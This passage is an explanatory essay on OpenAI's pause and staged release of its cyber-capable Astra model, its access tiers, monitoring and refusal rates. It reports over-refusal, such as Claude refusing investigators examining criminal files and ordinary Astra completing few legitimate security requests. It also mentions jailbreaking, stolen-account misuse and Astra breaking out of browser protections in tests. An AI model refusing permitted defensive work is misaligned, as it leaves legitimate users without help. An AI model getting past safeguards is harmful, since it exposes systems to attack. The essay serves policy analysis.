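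On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. At that level, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI announced a narrower pause, covering internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements.

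On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many other jobs involving Astra were waiting to move to more secure systems. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the new rules. OpenAI also extended its automatic monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

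On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The large training run had restarted on 28 August. The post also attributed the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, so the clearest stoppage was not a response to the threshold. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning.

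OpenAI slowed development and stopped parts of it, but it did not halt development in the ordinary sense. It has two possible defences. Until 1 September it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and the rule requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, which it was doing during those weeks. But the framework also calls for additional safeguards during development when a model is only forecast to reach Critical, and OpenAI kept working on Astra while it was still deciding what those safeguards should be.

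OpenAI also wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether it had complied. In the 2025 framework, the company said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite was still in progress on 18 August. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working in late September on a framework for the safety documents it thinks developers should produce before continuing such training.

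OpenAI's delay of Astra still mattered because it may be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). A written threshold probably made it harder for OpenAI to carry on as usual and say nothing.

The evidence that Astra had reached Critical was strong but not complete. In OpenAI's own tests, experts gave the model a goal, source code and standard tools, and stepped in only for safety and to check results. Astra took 29 hours to break out of the protections of a browser version that lacked some defences, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official version. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. In separate tests by Irregular, a security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its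 predecessor, but never beat a fully hardened target. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI was applying it cautiously.

None of these tests involved a novice. They show that the model needs no expert guidance once it has the right materials, but a novice would still have to assemble those materials and get past the safeguards.

### Who gets the full model

Most Astra users get a version that refuses much advanced security work. OpenAI first offered the restricted abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. Organisations apply for their teams, and individuals can apply by verifying their identity. Members must turn on extra account security. OpenAI also restricts access for organisations and places it considers high-risk.

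Ordinary Astra and the Daybreak Blue version differ greatly on some tasks. In OpenAI's test, ordinary Astra completes 2.4% of requests for a working demonstration that a flaw is exploitable, while the Daybreak Blue version completes 92%. For simulated attacks of the kind companies commission against themselves, the figures are 7.4% and 76.9%. But the Daybreak Blue version fully completes only 3.5% of the requests in a broader test of advanced cyber tasks, because the programme unlocks only defensive work.

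OpenAI can also restrict access for accounts that look risky. The model then refuses a wider range of requests, and monitoring covers more of the user's past activity.

When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview earlier in 2026, it restricted access to the whole model, offering it to selected organisations instead of the public. This is simpler to enforce, because someone without access has no filter to jailbreak, but it also denies everyone else the model's help with tasks unrelated to hacking. For models it releases widely, Anthropic's policy allows trusted users exemptions from some filters.

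Releasing a model in stages also lets a developer learn from a small group before millions of people have access. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 document, points out that a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, and says people will probably notice small-scale misuse before anything larger happens. That is plausible for hacking, which usually starts with many smaller incidents, but the first biological attack could already be a disaster.

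### The cost to defenders

Refusals hinder people who protect computer systems as well as people who attack them. A hospital's security team may need a working demonstration of an attack to learn whether its server is at risk, but an attacker would want the same demonstration. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would block some legitimate security work by agencies and businesses. The investigators at OALABS faced the same problem when Claude refused to help them examine a criminal's files.

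OpenAI's answer is Daybreak Blue, which raises the completion rate to 100% for finding, analysing and patching flaws. This works well for teams that are given access, but others have to wait while criminals look for a jailbreak or use another company's model. The case for refusing dangerous requests is stronger in biology, where far fewer people have a legitimate need for the answers and nobody can quickly distribute a fix for the body's vulnerabilities.

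Verification also excludes some honest people. Suppose 100,000 people apply for access and ten of them are criminals. If the checks stop 90% of the criminals and wrongly reject 5% of everyone else, they keep out nine criminals and about 5,000 honest applicants. Rejecting 5,000 people to stop nine ordinary thieves would be hard to defend, but it might be worth it to stop someone who could shut down a power grid.

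Some people are more likely than others to fail the checks. Students, freelancers and volunteers who maintain free software may struggle to prove a professional need, and people in some countries may be unable to pass at all. OpenAI's biology programme accepts only organisations. Accepting individuals for cyber work, gradually enlarging the programme and keeping a useful ordinary version available to everyone all reduce the problem.

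Identity checks also don't show whether the person using an account is the one who passed them. The intruder who broke into 14 companies was using Claude through a web designer's stolen access. Under its plans for Astra, OpenAI requires extra account security and keeps monitoring verified users because trusted accounts can be stolen.

### A head start of a few months

Restricting a model may seem pointless if an open-weight model with similar abilities and no enforceable safeguards will appear within months. Attackers using ARTEX already chose mostly cheap Chinese models.

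A delay is still useful if defenders can act during it. In its October 2026 policy paper, OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a short period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. In the earlier example of a million vulnerable machines, owners patch half of the remaining ones every ten days, so a 90-day head start would leave only about 2,000 exposed. But if the owners of 5% of the machines never install the patch, about 52,000 would still be vulnerable, and waiting longer would hardly help. Small water utilities with old controllers may well be among those owners.

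The head start is therefore most valuable when a company uses its restricted model to find software flaws and the software's makers fix them before others catch up. It is less valuable in biology, where months may be enough to improve the screening of orders for dangerous materials but not to prepare a country for a new disease.

Nobody can recall open weights once people have copied them, so testing before release matters more. OpenAI's framework calls for tougher tests when a company plans to release the weights. These tests include training the model further, as an attacker might.

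Both companies' policies already account for less careful competitors. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must announce the change, conclude that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace of development.

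That argument is persuasive, but every developer can make it about another developer. If each one only has to be slightly more careful than the least careful one, safeguards could weaken across the industry without any company breaking its own rules. Anthropic would prefer that outside bodies decide which developers must prove their models are safe and whether the proof is good enough.

### Skilled teams

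Testing what novices can do with AI may miss the people who gain most from it. One criticism in the commentary on OpenAI's framework is that the High cyber threshold emphasises automation, even though AI could make skilled hackers far more productive before it automates their work. Strong teams in the hacking contests also gained a lot from AI, and a few such teams could do more damage than thousands of beginners who give up at the first obstacle.

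Anthropic's second weapons threshold partly addresses this objection, because it concerns a well-funded team that already has trained scientists. OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology also covers help to experts. For Astra, OpenAI also considered whether the model reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attack requires, for well-resourced groups as well as small ones. An expert can still benefit from reductions in time, cost or effort.

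A competent team that wants to make a known weapon more quickly falls between these policies' thresholds, because it is neither a novice nor inventing anything new. Safeguards adopted for novices will hinder such a team somewhat, but its members can ask better questions, spot wrong answers and spend weeks looking for a jailbreak. Anthropic therefore recommends stronger protection at its second threshold, enough that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably or steal it.

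It is also harder to test how much a model helps experts than how much it helps novices. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 beginners, most of them students. Anthropic's higher threshold concerns the work of specialists who, it estimates, may number only in the hundreds worldwide. That is too few to fill many trials, even if they were willing to take part.
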